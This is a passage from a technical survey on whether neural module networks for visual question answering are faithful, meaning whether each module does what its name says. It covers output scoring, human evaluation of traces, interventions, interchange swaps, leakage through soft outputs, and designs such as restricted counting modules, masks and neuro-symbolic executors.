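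*CLEVR-Ref+* (2019) measured the full overlap after every step. Its network ends with a module that turns internal features into an outline of the objects a phrase describes. The researchers attached this trained module to each intermediate step and compared the resulting outlines with the correct ones. Overlap stayed high at nearly every step but fell by an average of 0.66 after the `Unique` module, which should pass on the one object found so far. The outline after `Unique` often resembled everything except that object, and the next module restored a normal outline.

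This resembles the inverted `find` module described earlier, where one module reverses the selection and the next compensates. But `Unique` may instead store the right object in a form that the outlining module decodes incorrectly, because the outlining module learned to decode only the features that arrive at the end of a program, and `Unique` never comes last.

In *Neuro-Symbolic VQA*, Berlot-Attwell (2021) contrasts these mostly good results with the poor ones on NLVR2. The networks differ, but so do the pictures and the metrics, and simple rendered shapes are much easier to recognise than safety pins.

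### Later measures

Automatic labels are also possible for photographs if someone has already listed the objects in them. *Meta Module Network for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2019) ran each program on GQA's object annotations to get the expected result of every step. The network's top choice was the expected box 59% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. Accuracy was 44% for steps that relate one object to another. But when a step should return several objects, the label keeps only the first, so this test can't show whether `find[dogs]` finds all the dogs.

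*Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering* (2020) compares complete sets of objects. Its model builds its own tree from a question's words and assigns a set of objects to each phrase. On CLEVR, the average F1 for these sets was 95.9%, counting only the 83.1% of expected phrases that the model used in its tree.

Such measurements did not become routine. In 2023, Aissa and colleagues still reported answer accuracy and inspected intermediate outputs by plotting them.

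Recent work on vision-language models, which write out their reasoning in sentences, often replaces annotators with another AI model. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) has a model judge whether each statement about an image is accurate, and reports that its verdicts correlate highly with human ones. In *CodeV* (2025), the judge checks whether an image clearly shows any object the question mentions. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) asks GPT-4o whether the visual evidence in a reasoning chain supports the answer, and whether it can answer correctly from that evidence alone. In *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models*, Rahman (2026) also checks whether behaviour changes when the visual evidence does, and considers no single check sufficient.

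Judges of this kind save the cost of drawing boxes, but most of them test a weaker property than module-wise faithfulness. Suppose an image shows several black dogs and a white one, and `find[dogs]` returns only the black dogs for the question "How many black dogs are there?" Each box shows a dog, and together the boxes are enough to answer the question. A judge that checks only accuracy and sufficiency would approve the output, but an annotator who had drawn a box around the white dog would mark it as missing.

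## Does a readable trace show how the answer was reached and where an error began?

Running a module network produces a trace, which consists of the program and the output of every module. Someone who treats the trace as an explanation of the answer assumes that the trace looks sensible, that the outputs in it are correct, and that later modules use those outputs as the program specifies.

Any of these can be true without the others. In the earlier collapse, `find` returned the black dogs but left out the white one. That output is wrong, but the trace looks sensible to anyone who doesn't check for the white dog.

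Suppose that `find` and `filter` are both perfect, but `count` doesn't use their lists and works out the number from the visual features of the boxes. Every output is correct, so scoring outputs against annotations would not reveal that the trace doesn't explain the answer. This could happen in the NLVR2 networks, because each box's features already carry information about the sentence that `count` could use to determine what to look for.

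### What people can tell from a trace

Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, tested traces on people. Their module network, Stack-NMN, runs every module at each step and mixes the results in learned proportions. They compared it with MAC, which also works in steps and highlights parts of the picture and the question at each one, but has no named modules.

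The participants saw these highlights for CLEVR questions. In one task, they rated how clearly they understood what the network was doing, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In the other, they predicted whether the network's answer was right without seeing the answer. Half the answers were wrong, so guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

| Network | Clarity | Correct predictions | 95% confidence interval | Network's own accuracy |
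|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, trained with expert programs | 3.47 | 54.5% | 47.6–61.4% | 96.5% |
| Stack-NMN, trained without them | 3.33 | 62.5% | 55.8–69.2% | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% | 49.6–63.4% | 98.9% |

The network with the highest clarity rating had the lowest rate of correct predictions, and only the version of Stack-NMN trained without expert programs was reliably above chance. But the three intervals overlap, and their width implies only about 200 judgements per network. The 8-point gap between the two versions of Stack-NMN therefore has a margin of error of almost 10 points and could be due to chance. The clarity ratings favour the modular network more strongly, but MAC's traces may have been harder to follow because they always had 12 steps, more than Stack-NMN used on average.

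Hu and colleagues suspect that a network trained on expert programs may learn to imitate them, and so display an intuitive program that doesn't reflect how it solves the problem. The trace shows only the module with the largest share at each step, so they also tested the network running only that module. Accuracy fell from 96.5% to 94.8% with expert programs and from 93.0% to 90.0% without them, so the displayed modules were nearly always enough to produce the answer. If the program trained on expert examples is misleading, the more likely reason is that the modules don't perform the operations they are named after.

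Even if people could usually predict from a trace whether the answer was right, the trace might not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted commas and would make better decisions, but the highlights would not show how the system reached its answers. Similarly, people could predict a module network's failures from untidy highlights without understanding how the network works.

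Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so the two will always differ on some inputs, and they call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. The kind of input matters for module networks, since `find` scored 0.71 for dogs and 0.05 for safety pins in the same network. Subramanian and colleagues describe their scores as one example of this graded approach.

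### Changing an output and watching the answer

Researchers can test whether later modules use an output by changing it and seeing what happens to the answer, which is called an intervention. A simple intervention replaces a module's output with something uninformative. *ViperGPT* (2023) applies this to a system in which a language model writes a Python program that calls ready-made vision models. For example, `find` can be made to return the whole picture every time. If accuracy hardly drops, the module probably contributes little. A large drop shows that the module matters, but not that it does the job its name describes.

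Inserting a module's correct output is more informative. Suppose `find` misses one of the two black dogs and the network answers 1. A researcher adds the missing dog to the list and reruns the rest of the program. If `filter` and `count` work as named, the answer becomes 2, and the error began in `find`. If the answer stays at 1, a later module either makes an error or doesn't use the list.

Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, found this kind of disuse in vision-language models, which have no named modules. They asked each model for a fact about a scene, such as the number of chairs. In a separate request, they described two changes to the scene and asked for the result. Qwen3.5-9B reported the starting fact correctly in 100 of 160 cases but got the result wrong in 50 of those 100. When the researchers supplied the starting fact, it got all 50 right. A larger version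 failed in only 11 of 96 such cases, and supplying the fact corrected all 11.

The models could therefore carry out the changes and could state the fact they needed, but they often didn't combine the two. A module network has an advantage here because its wiring passes the output of `find` to the next module. But that module doesn't have to rely on the output if the same information is available elsewhere.

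### When two errors cancel

Correcting a module can also make the answer worse. Suppose `find[dogs]` returns only black dogs and `filter` returns its input unchanged, as in the collapse described earlier. The table shows what happens on the same picture when a researcher corrects one or both modules.

| Corrected module | Count of black dogs (should be 2) | Count of white dogs (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
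| Neither | 2 | 2 |
| `find` only | 3 | 3 |
| `filter` only | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1 |

For black dogs, the two errors cancel out. Correcting only `find` makes the right answer wrong, because it adds the white dog to the list and `filter` fails to remove it. For white dogs, the original answer is wrong, and correcting either module alone doesn't fix it. A developer who corrected one module at a time couldn't trace the error to a single module, because it comes from how the two divide the work. Subramanian and colleagues give this difficulty in locating errors as one reason collapsed modules are undesirable.

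Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, saw similar effects in a working system that captioned photographs. Its first component listed words for what was in the picture, a language model turned the words into 500 candidate captions, and a third component picked the best one. Crowd workers corrected each component's output for 1,000 photographs, and the researchers fed the corrections back into the system.

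| Components corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Word detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Caption picker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting the caption picker helped more than correcting the word detector, which the designers had expected to be the best place for improvements. Some corrections made captions worse. In one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers removed it, the language model produced a caption about a person instead, because it assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses. Correcting only the detector's verbs lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%, partly because the language model couldn't form sensible sentences from the corrected words.

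Improving one model can make a larger system worse, even after the models that depend on it have been retrained. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows this in a system that detects cars and pedestrians.

The components of the captioning system were trained separately. Modules trained end to end learn together, so they have more opportunity to compensate for one another's errors. If accuracy drops after a correction, the correction may still be right and may have exposed a second error.

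### Swapping outputs between inputs

An inserted value can itself cause errors. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports an experiment on a network that identifies birds from features such as wing colour. The researchers used only pictures for which the network had already predicted every feature correctly, so correcting the features should have changed nothing. But they followed a common practice of setting the features of any hidden body part to zero, and the error rate rose to more than seven times its original level. A bird whose wings are out of view may still have black wings, so the zeros supplied false information.

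*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to insert only values that the model itself produces. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a test of this kind, the interchange intervention, which Geiger and others introduced in 2020. Its example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the sum at some internal location, and then adds z.

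To test this, a researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the values at that location. The researcher then runs it on (1, 2, 3), but overwrites the location with the recorded values. If the hypothesis is right, the location now holds 4 + 5 = 9, and the network should output

9 + 3 = 12

instead of 6. If the prediction holds for every pair of inputs, and a matching test succeeds for the location that holds z, the simple procedure is a causal abstraction of the network. This means that changing a step in the procedure has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. In practice the match is usually partial, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) measures it as the proportion of swaps for which the procedure and the network give the same output.

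Geiger and colleagues contrast this with probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to read information from a network's internal values. A probe can find information that the network never uses. Scoring module outputs has the same limitation, because it compares the outputs with annotations without checking whether the rest of the network uses them.

In an ordinary network, researchers must search for the location that holds each intermediate value. A module network has a known place for each one, which should make it easier to test the trace by replacing a module's output. Box lists from different pictures don't correspond, so the replacement should come from another question about the same picture. Suppose the network is answering "How many dogs are there?" about a picture of three dogs and one bag, and a researcher replaces the output of `find[dogs]` with that of `find[bags]`.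 If the network computes its answer as the program describes, the answer should change from 3 to 1. But it may still answer 3 if `count` takes its information from box features that depend on the question.

The test detects information that reaches a module by a route not shown in the program. It matters less where `count` receives only the list, because the swapped run is then identical to a normal run on the question about bags. It could clarify the earlier case in which `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes and `count` still answered three. If the answer stayed the same after a swap, `count` was probably relying on the box features, but if it changed, the seemingly meaningless probabilities contained information that `count` could decode.

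But swapping can't replace annotations. In the earlier network, `find` selects everything except the dogs and `count` subtracts the number of selected boxes from 36. With one box per object, `find[bags]` selects 35 boxes for a picture with one bag, and `count` outputs 1. The swap gives the answer expected from the program, although `find` does the opposite of what its name implies. Inserting the correct list would expose the problem, because `count` would receive one box and output 35.

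Sun and Toneva (2026) similarly warn, in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, that a network must match a proposed procedure to implement it, but a match does not guarantee that it does. They also cite earlier work which found that several procedures can fit the same network.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* sets a stricter standard, compositional faithfulness, which requires the explanation of each component to be detailed enough to reconstruct what that component computes, within a chosen tolerance. A reader should be able to predict the output of `filter[black]` for the lists it might receive, including lists that `find` doesn't normally produce. A `filter` that returns its list unchanged may look correct as long as `find` supplies only black dogs, but it fails when the list includes a white one. The result therefore depends on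 which inputs the researcher tests, and the paper notes that including interventions makes the explanation causally faithful.

### What soft outputs can carry

A module can also pass hidden information through the output that the trace displays. The scoring rule for NLVR2 counts every probability above 0.5 as a selection, but later modules receive the exact numbers. Suppose that, for the question about black dogs, `find` gives the four boxes these probabilities:

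| Black dog | Black dog | White dog | Black bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.02 |

`find` gives all three dogs probabilities above 0.5 and the bag a probability below it, so its F1 is 1. If `filter` changes nothing and `count` has learned to ignore boxes below 0.7, the network correctly answers 2. A value of 0.55 means "dog" under the scoring rule, but `count` treats it as "not a black dog". The graph-based `count` does learn to ignore boxes with low probabilities, so this could happen.

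Researchers call the effect leakage and have studied it mainly in concept bottleneck models. These models first predict concepts that people can understand, such as "black wings", and then use the concept scores to predict an answer, such as the species of a bird. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of leakage with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C₁ and C₂ be the true labels of two concepts, Ĉ₁ the model's representation of the first, and Y the correct answer. Then

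inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉ₁; C₂) > I(C₁; C₂)

task leakage: I(Ĉ₁; Y) > I(C₁; Y)

In the example, the score for "dog" contains more information about "black" than a true label for "dog" would, which is inter-concept leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga also counts designs as leakage if the final predictor receives extra information directly from the input. The flexible `count` module has this kind of bypass because it receives the visual features of the boxes.

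*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates leakage with artificial data in which the concept labels contain no information about the answer. A model that passed on soft scores still achieved high accuracy. When the researchers rounded the scores to 0 or 1, accuracy fell to about 50%, the expected level. Rounding doesn't fully solve the problem, since *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that weaker leakage occurs even with values of 0 and 1. Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty, such as a probability of 0.6 for a dog half hidden behind a sofa.

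*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that even accurate concepts can leak, and that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly affect performance. The paper measures leakage by predicting the answer from the concepts that should be least informative about it. If the model's scores for those concepts predict the answer better than the concepts' true labels do, the scores must contain extra information about the answer.

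Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign. If a model must recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales, a strict bottleneck will reduce its accuracy. A model that leaks can still respond properly when people correct its concepts, if it was trained with such corrections. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tests models with both corrections and deliberate errors. Corrections should improve the answers and errors should make them worse, but a model that bypasses its concepts should respond less to both.

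This is a good argument for keeping useful information in a model, but it doesn't make the trace a full explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a reader can't fully reconstruct the reasoning from the concept scores, but replies that the same is true of any model with an incomplete set of concepts. A module network with benign leakage might be accurate and correctable, yet its trace would still leave out part of how it reached the answer.

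### Which tests have researchers run on module networks?

Most published evidence concerns how traces look and whether module outputs are correct, with much less on how later modules use those outputs.

| Test | Use on module networks |
|---|---|
| People rate traces and predict failures | Stack-NMN on CLEVR |
| Compare outputs with annotations | Several networks on NLVR2, DROP, CLEVR and GQA |
| Replace one module with another | "Left" for "right" and similar swaps on CLEVR |
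| Run only the modules shown in the trace | Stack-NMN on CLEVR |
| Disable a module | *ViperGPT*, whose modules are ready-made |
| Insert a module's correct output | No known published test |
| Swap outputs between inputs | No known published test |
| Measure leakage through soft outputs | No known published test |

Geiger and colleagues ran their interchange tests on two networks that judge how pairs of sentences relate logically. Neither network has named modules. The more accurate one, based on the language model BERT, partly followed the expected steps, while the other showed no sign of doing so. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich, Putze and Schultz, 2023) proposes a measure of whether a visual question answering system relies on the objects relevant to a question, but it assesses the whole system rather than each module.

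The missing tests would need few new labels. Annotators have already drawn the correct boxes for the NLVR2 test, and researchers could insert these in place of a module's output. They would have to choose one proposed box per object so that duplicates don't inflate the count. Swapping outputs between two questions about the same picture would need no boxes, since the network's answer to the second question could serve as the prediction.

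## Does limiting what a module can compute or see make it faithful?

A module can take over another module's job only if it has enough learned weights to do the extra work and access to the information it requires. Designers can restrict either. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on NLVR2 by training the same network with three different `count` modules. Every program in that dataset has `count` near the top of its tree, so the training signal from the final answer must pass through `count` to reach `find` and `filter`.

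### Three ways to count

In these formulas, pᵢ is the probability that `count` receives for box i, and vᵢ is the list of numbers that describes what the box looks like.

| Module | Formula | What it receives | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | FF₁(LayerNorm(FF₂(Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ))) | Probabilities and visual features | Two small neural networks |
| Sum-count | Σᵢ pᵢ | Probabilities | None |
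| Graph-count | √(Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ) | Probabilities and box positions | Fewer than 300 |

Layer-count is the `count` module of the flexible network described earlier. It contains two neural networks, FF₁ and FF₂. LayerNorm rescales a list of numbers to a standard spread. Graph-count builds a table C of links between boxes; the table is explained below.

| Module | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 for `find` alone |
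|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

Both restricted modules more than double the faithfulness score but lower accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 points. The difference comes partly from how each module passes corrections down the tree. If the count is too low, Sum-count gives every box the same push upwards. Sum-count has no weights to adjust, so `find` and `filter` must make the whole correction.

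With Layer-count, training can correct the count by changing FF₁ and FF₂ and leave `find` as it was. The signal that does reach `find` is also less reliable. If g stands for everything Layer-count does to the weighted sum z = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ, then

∂count/∂pᵢ = ∇g(z) · vᵢ

This value depends on the features of the box and on what g has learned so far. For a box that shows a dog, it can be close to zero or even negative. If it is negative, a count that is too low pushes the dog's probability down.

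LayerNorm may further weaken the link between `find`'s probabilities and the count. If FF₂ is linear with no bias term, halving every probability halves the vector that reaches LayerNorm, and LayerNorm cancels the halving. Layer-count would then output the same number whether `find` gave the dogs 0.8 or 0.4, although only 0.8 counts as a selection in the faithfulness test. Two identical dogs would also produce the same output as one, so the module would have to get the number from details in the visual features. A bias term in FF₂ would reduce this effect.

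Sum-count's training signal can still fail to identify which module made an error. In `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`, the final probability for a box is the product of `find`'s probability pᵢ and `filter`'s score sᵢ. The derivative of the count is sᵢ with respect to pᵢ, and pᵢ with respect to sᵢ. If both modules give a white dog a 1, the count is too high and both get an equal push downwards, even though only `filter` is wrong.

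### What addition gets wrong

Adding the boxes' probabilities treats many weak possibilities as one strong one. In the earlier example, 20 boxes at 5% each add up to a count of 1. This is the correct average, but the network then fits a narrow bell curve around 1, which gives exactly one object a probability of about 95%. If the boxes are independent, their probabilities imply a 36% chance of no objects, 38% of one, and 26% of two or more.

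Overlapping boxes cause a different problem. If three boxes around the same dog each have a probability of 1, they add up to 3. `find` could correct the count by selecting one box and rejecting the other two, but the boxes look almost alike and `find` scores them one at a time, so giving each about 1/3 is easier to learn. All three probabilities would then be below 0.5, and the faithfulness test would record the dog as missed. Addition can therefore push `find` away from the correct output. This would fit Sum-count's results, since it has the highest precision and the lowest recall of the three modules.

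Graph-count (Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett, 2018, *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering*) is designed to avoid both problems. It counts links between boxes. In a picture of two dogs, for example, two boxes might coincide exactly on the first dog and one might surround the second, each with a probability of 1.

1. Link every box to every box, including itself, and give each link the weight pᵢpⱼ. There are nine links, and √9 = 3, the same result as addition.
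2. Multiply each link by 1 − IoU, so that links between coinciding boxes disappear, along with each box's link to itself. Four links remain, all between the two dogs.
3. Estimate how many boxes share each object by comparing their links. The first dog has two boxes, so halve every link that involves one of them. The four links now add up to 2.
4. Restore each box's link to itself, again halved for the two duplicates. These add ½ + ½ + 1 = 2.

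The total is 4, and √4 = 2, the correct count.

Real boxes overlap only partly and real probabilities fall between 0 and 1, so eight learned curves adjust the values. Zhang and colleagues made each curve run from 0 to 1 and never fall, because they wanted a higher probability never to lower the count. Each curve has 16 weights, for a total of 128 in their version. On an artificial counting task without noise, the curve for link weights became a step close to 1 that reduced lower values to almost 0. A link between two 5% boxes has a weight of 0.0025, so the 20 weak boxes would give a count of about 0 with such a curve.

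In the same artificial task, Graph-count beat addition in most settings, though the two were close when boxes were both crowded and noisy. On real photographs, adding Graph-count to a standard question-answering network raised accuracy on "how many" questions from 51.7% to 57.0%. Deleting overlapping boxes by a fixed rule instead gave 51.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rule fails because its output changes in jumps, so the training algorithm has no gradual improvement to follow.

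Graph-count handles duplicates better than Sum-count's addition, but its faithfulness score on NLVR2 is no higher. One possible reason is that a curve that suppresses low probabilities also suppresses the training signal for them. If `find` gives a real dog a probability of only 0.1, Sum-count passes back the full signal to raise it, while Graph-count may pass back almost none. The ranking also changes with the scoring rule. Graph-count leads by 0.04 under lenient overlap, trails by 0.05 when the test scores each use of a module separately, and ties when the test pools the boxes.

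The gains over Layer-count also vary by module. They are largest for `find`, whereas `relocate` drops from 0.27 with Layer-count to 0.26 with Sum-count and 0.19 with Graph-count. `relocate` contains a small neural network that receives visual features, and this network did not change in the comparison.

If Subramanian and colleagues measured accuracy on all 5,772 development examples for which they had programs, two equally good networks could differ by up to about 1.7 points by chance, or somewhat less because both answer the same questions. Sum-count's loss of 2.8 points is clearly larger than that, but Graph-count's loss of 1.6 points could be due to chance.

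### Passing masks instead of features

Designers can also limit what modules pass to one another. In *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, every module outputs a feature map of 128 × 14 × 14 = 25,088 numbers, so a module that should find red objects can pass on their colours, shapes and positions, along with anything else that helps later modules. The modules share a generic design, and one with a single input has about 295,000 weights.

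These feature maps can't be read directly. The paper's evidence that modules do their jobs came from pictures of gradients, which mark the parts of the image where a small change would most affect the answer scores. *Transparency by Design* shows why such pictures are unreliable for intermediate steps. In its example, changing a later module from querying colour to querying size changed the gradient picture for an earlier module that should locate a brown cylinder. The earlier module's output could not have changed, because it runs first.

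*Transparency by Design* introduces a network in which modules that select objects instead pass on a mask, with one number between 0 and 1 for each position in the picture. On a 14 × 14 grid, that is 196 numbers rather than 25,088. The next module multiplies the image features by the mask, so it can't ignore the mask as modules in some earlier networks could. The `And` and `Or` modules have no learned parameters. `And` takes the smaller of two mask values at each position, and `Or` takes the larger.

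The restriction doesn't cover the whole network. Modules that read off a property, compare two properties or count still output full feature maps, and the test of the masks doesn't cover them. For the masks themselves, faithfulness improved in two steps:

| Version | Mask recall | Mask precision | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.41 | 98.7% |
| With a penalty on mask values | 0.92 | 0.90 | 98.5% |
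| With the penalty and a 28 × 28 grid | 0.99 | 0.98 | 99.1% |

The penalty adds the mask values, multiplied by 0.00000025, to the training loss. Even a mask with a 1 in all 196 positions would add only about 0.00005. Such a small penalty can remove the faint background attention described earlier because removing it did not make the answers less accurate. It would probably do much less against a `find` module that does `filter`'s job, because the wrong mask values then help produce the right answer.

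The penalty alone lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The finer grid raised it by more than that because it separated objects that stood close together. In one example, the network with the coarse grid blurred a narrow gap between two objects and misclassified the cylinder in it as a sphere, while the network with the finer grid classified it correctly. The researchers noticed both problems by looking at the masks, so readable outputs also helped them improve accuracy.

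### Why the restrictions cost so little on CLEVR

On CLEVR, the network that passes masks is more accurate than the one with generic modules, which reached 96.9%. On NLVR2, both restricted `count` modules lowered accuracy. A flexible module is most useful when an earlier step has made an error, which happens less on CLEVR.

Counting shows this most directly. The `count` operation in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) uses plain addition, the same formula as Sum-count, and the system answered 98.2% of CLEVR's counting questions correctly. Its object detector was trained on 4,000 computer-drawn scenes and usually has clearly separated shapes to find. In NLVR2's photographs, many boxes overlap and some objects have no suitable box. Unlike Sum-count, Layer-count can use visual features to compensate for a missing or repeated box.

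The questions also differ. CLEVR's generated questions always fit their programs, but Subramanian and colleagues found some NLVR2 sentences that their modules can't express, such as a claim that two trifle desserts are "virtually identical". A network with a flexible module might still guess the answer from the visual features. The generic-module network gives an idea of how much CLEVR's artificial questions help. One version correctly answered 95.4% of CLEVR's questions but only 54.0% of questions that people wrote about the same kind of scenes, or 66.6% after further training on such questions.

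CLEVR also had far more training data, with about 700,000 questions and their programs, compared with 26,311 examples for NLVR2. No experiment separates these causes, so their relative importance is unknown.

The two datasets also differ in how faithful a network with a flexible counting module can be. In *Transparency by Design*, the counting module is a neural network that receives image features, much like Layer-count. Yet even before the penalty, the masks below it were mostly correct on the objects themselves, probably because its image features come from a network that never receives the question. If the question is "How many red cubes are there?", the mask is the module's only source of information about which objects to count. In the NLVR2 network, the box features also give Layer-count this information, because they already reflect the sentence. If this is right, the information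 a module receives may matter more for faithfulness than the number of weights it has.

### Hiding words from a module

The NLVR2 network's word vectors, which come from LXMERT, cause a similar problem because the vector for one word can contain information about the others.

In an example from Subramanian and colleagues, `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in a picture. The sentence contained the word "eating" and none of the llamas was eating, so they suggest that the module was in effect looking for llamas that were eating. A later step that keeps only llamas that are eating would correctly return an empty list, so the error resembles the earlier collapse of `find` and `filter`.

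To prevent this, they blanked out every word that a module is not supposed to use and had LXMERT compute the module's input from the remaining words. `find[llamas]` then selected the correct boxes. Across the test set, hiding these words raised the F1 of the Graph-count network from 0.28 to 0.33, while accuracy fell from 69.6% to 67.3%.

The modules missed fewer objects, with recall rising from 0.39 to 0.51, but selected more wrong ones, with precision falling from 0.37 to 0.29. `find` improved from 0.31 to 0.38, `filter` and `with-relation` hardly changed, and `relocate` dropped from 0.19 to 0.13. The overall gain appears under all four scoring rules, but ranges from 0.02 to 0.09 depending on the rule.

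Accuracy probably drops partly because modules legitimately need some context. The word "bat" alone doesn't specify whether `find` should look for an animal or a piece of sports equipment. The rest of the sentence usually makes this clear, but it could also give `find` the information that the bat should be black. Blanking out words removes both kinds of information.

Hiding words works better when the modules have been pretrained on labelled examples of their tasks. With pretraining, it raised F1 from 0.36 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, rather than the 2.3 points lost without pretraining. This makes sense if hiding words rules out one wrong solution but doesn't help a module find the right one.

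### Fixed operations

The strictest approach is to write the operations by hand and use neural networks only to recognise objects and read questions. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) presents such a system, NS-VQA. One neural network turns the picture into a list of objects, each with a shape, colour, size, material and position. A second network turns the question into a program, which ordinary Python functions run on the list. The function for blue objects, for instance, returns every object the list describes as blue.

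*Learning Dynamics of Attention* (Kim and Lee, 2019) compares networks by their accuracy on CLEVR and the labels each one needs. The table lists these figures alongside what each network passes between its steps.

| Network | Passed between steps | Program labels | Object labels | Accuracy | Accuracy on counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* | Feature maps | Yes | No | 96.9% | 92.7% |
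| *Transparency by Design* | Mainly masks | Yes | No | 99.1% | 97.6% |
| Mao and colleagues | One probability per object | No | Only to train the detector | 98.9% | 98.2% |
| Yi and colleagues | Lists of objects | Yes | Yes | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| MAC, which has no named modules | Not applicable | No | No | 98.9% | 97.2% |

Fixed operations don't prevent high accuracy on CLEVR. NS-VQA reached 99.8% with 270 program labels, while the two networks at the top of the table used 700,000. However, NS-VQA had the most help, because it learned from scenes with every object labelled.

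Fixed operations guarantee that `filter` filters and `count` counts. Anyone with the list of objects and the program can work out by hand the same answer the system gives. NS-VQA also builds the list before it uses the question, so the list is the same for every question about a picture. It can't, for example, leave out a white dog for a question about black dogs and include it for a question about all dogs. The list has little room for hidden information because it takes up less than 100 bytes per picture, compared with at least 20,000 for the features that the generic modules use.

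A fixed executor also pushes the network that writes the programs towards correct ones, because it can't adapt to a wrong program. Learned modules can adapt and still produce the right answer. Yi and colleagues report that the generic-module network tended to produce long, wrong programs that led to correct answers. After training with 9,000 correct programs, it recovered only about half of the programs, though its developers report that it answered 88.6% of questions correctly with the same number. Some of the mismatched programs may have been equivalent to the correct ones, so this gap may overstate the problem. NS-VQA, whose functions are fixed, recovered 88% of the programs after training with only 500 correct ones.

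When one function's output doesn't fit the next function's input, NS-VQA raises an error and picks an answer at random. The answer may be right by luck, but the trace shows that the program failed.

None of this guarantees that the list of objects is correct. Yi and colleagues trained one version on pictures in which cubes and cylinders never shared a colour, and it learned to recognise shapes by their colours, even though all the shape labels in the training data were correct. Accuracy dropped from 99.8% to 63.9% on pictures with the colours swapped. When the team gave the shape network grey-scale pictures instead, accuracy on the swapped colours rose to 98.4%, while accuracy on the original colours fell by only 0.2 points. Removing colour worked because the designers knew exactly which information the network should do without. That is harder to know in advance for "dog" or "safety pin".

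NS-VQA also makes mistakes when objects are hidden behind others. In scenes from the video game Minecraft, most of its wrong answers came from objects that were largely out of view. The Python functions worked correctly, but the list of objects they were given was wrong.

### Fixed operations with concepts learned from answers

NS-VQA needs labelled scenes because its functions work with definite lists, which don't let a wrong answer show how to adjust the recognition network. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner keeps the operations fixed but has them work with probabilities, so it can learn what "red" or "cube" looks like from questions and answers. Its main operations are

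filter: outᵢ = min(inᵢ, score of object i for the concept)
exist: maxᵢ inᵢ
count: Σᵢ inᵢ

*Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025), a more recent overview, describes the same combination of learned concepts and a symbolic program executor.

Because the operations are fixed, the system has less to learn. With 10% of CLEVR's training pictures, it still scored 98.9%, while the mask-passing network fell to 54.2% and MAC to 67.3%. Giving the mask-passing network the outlines of the objects raised its score only to 55.0%, so access to outlines doesn't explain the difference. Mao and colleagues think the other networks do worse because they must also learn operations such as counting.

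The concepts were about 99% accurate for colour, shape, size and material on CLEVR. Every question uses the same score for "red", and the system computes each object's features without seeing the question. "Cube" therefore can't mean "red cube" in one question and "any cube" in another, as it could in the NLVR2 network. But a minimum of 0, like a product of 0, doesn't show which input was 0.

Learning also depended on the order of the questions. Mao and colleagues began with simple questions about scenes of three objects or fewer, then added relations and larger scenes. When they didn't limit the number of objects at the start, the recognition network did no better than guessing, even though all the operations were correct from the beginning.

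Spatial relations were harder to learn than colours and shapes because of the form of the questions. In CLEVR's programs, a `filter` step always follows a step such as "left of the cube". If a question asks for the size of the red object to the left of the cube, and the scene contains only one red object, the system can include every object in its list for "left of the cube", because `filter[red]` will remove the others. The system then answers correctly without having learned what "left" means. Mao and colleagues added questions that count all the objects to the left of something, where any extra object makes the answer wrong.

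This is another reasoning shortcut. Fixing the operations confines such errors to the concepts and makes them easier to find. In one failure on CLEVR, the program looked for a blue metal cylinder and stopped because it found none. The system had described the object as a blue rubber cylinder, so the error was in the material.

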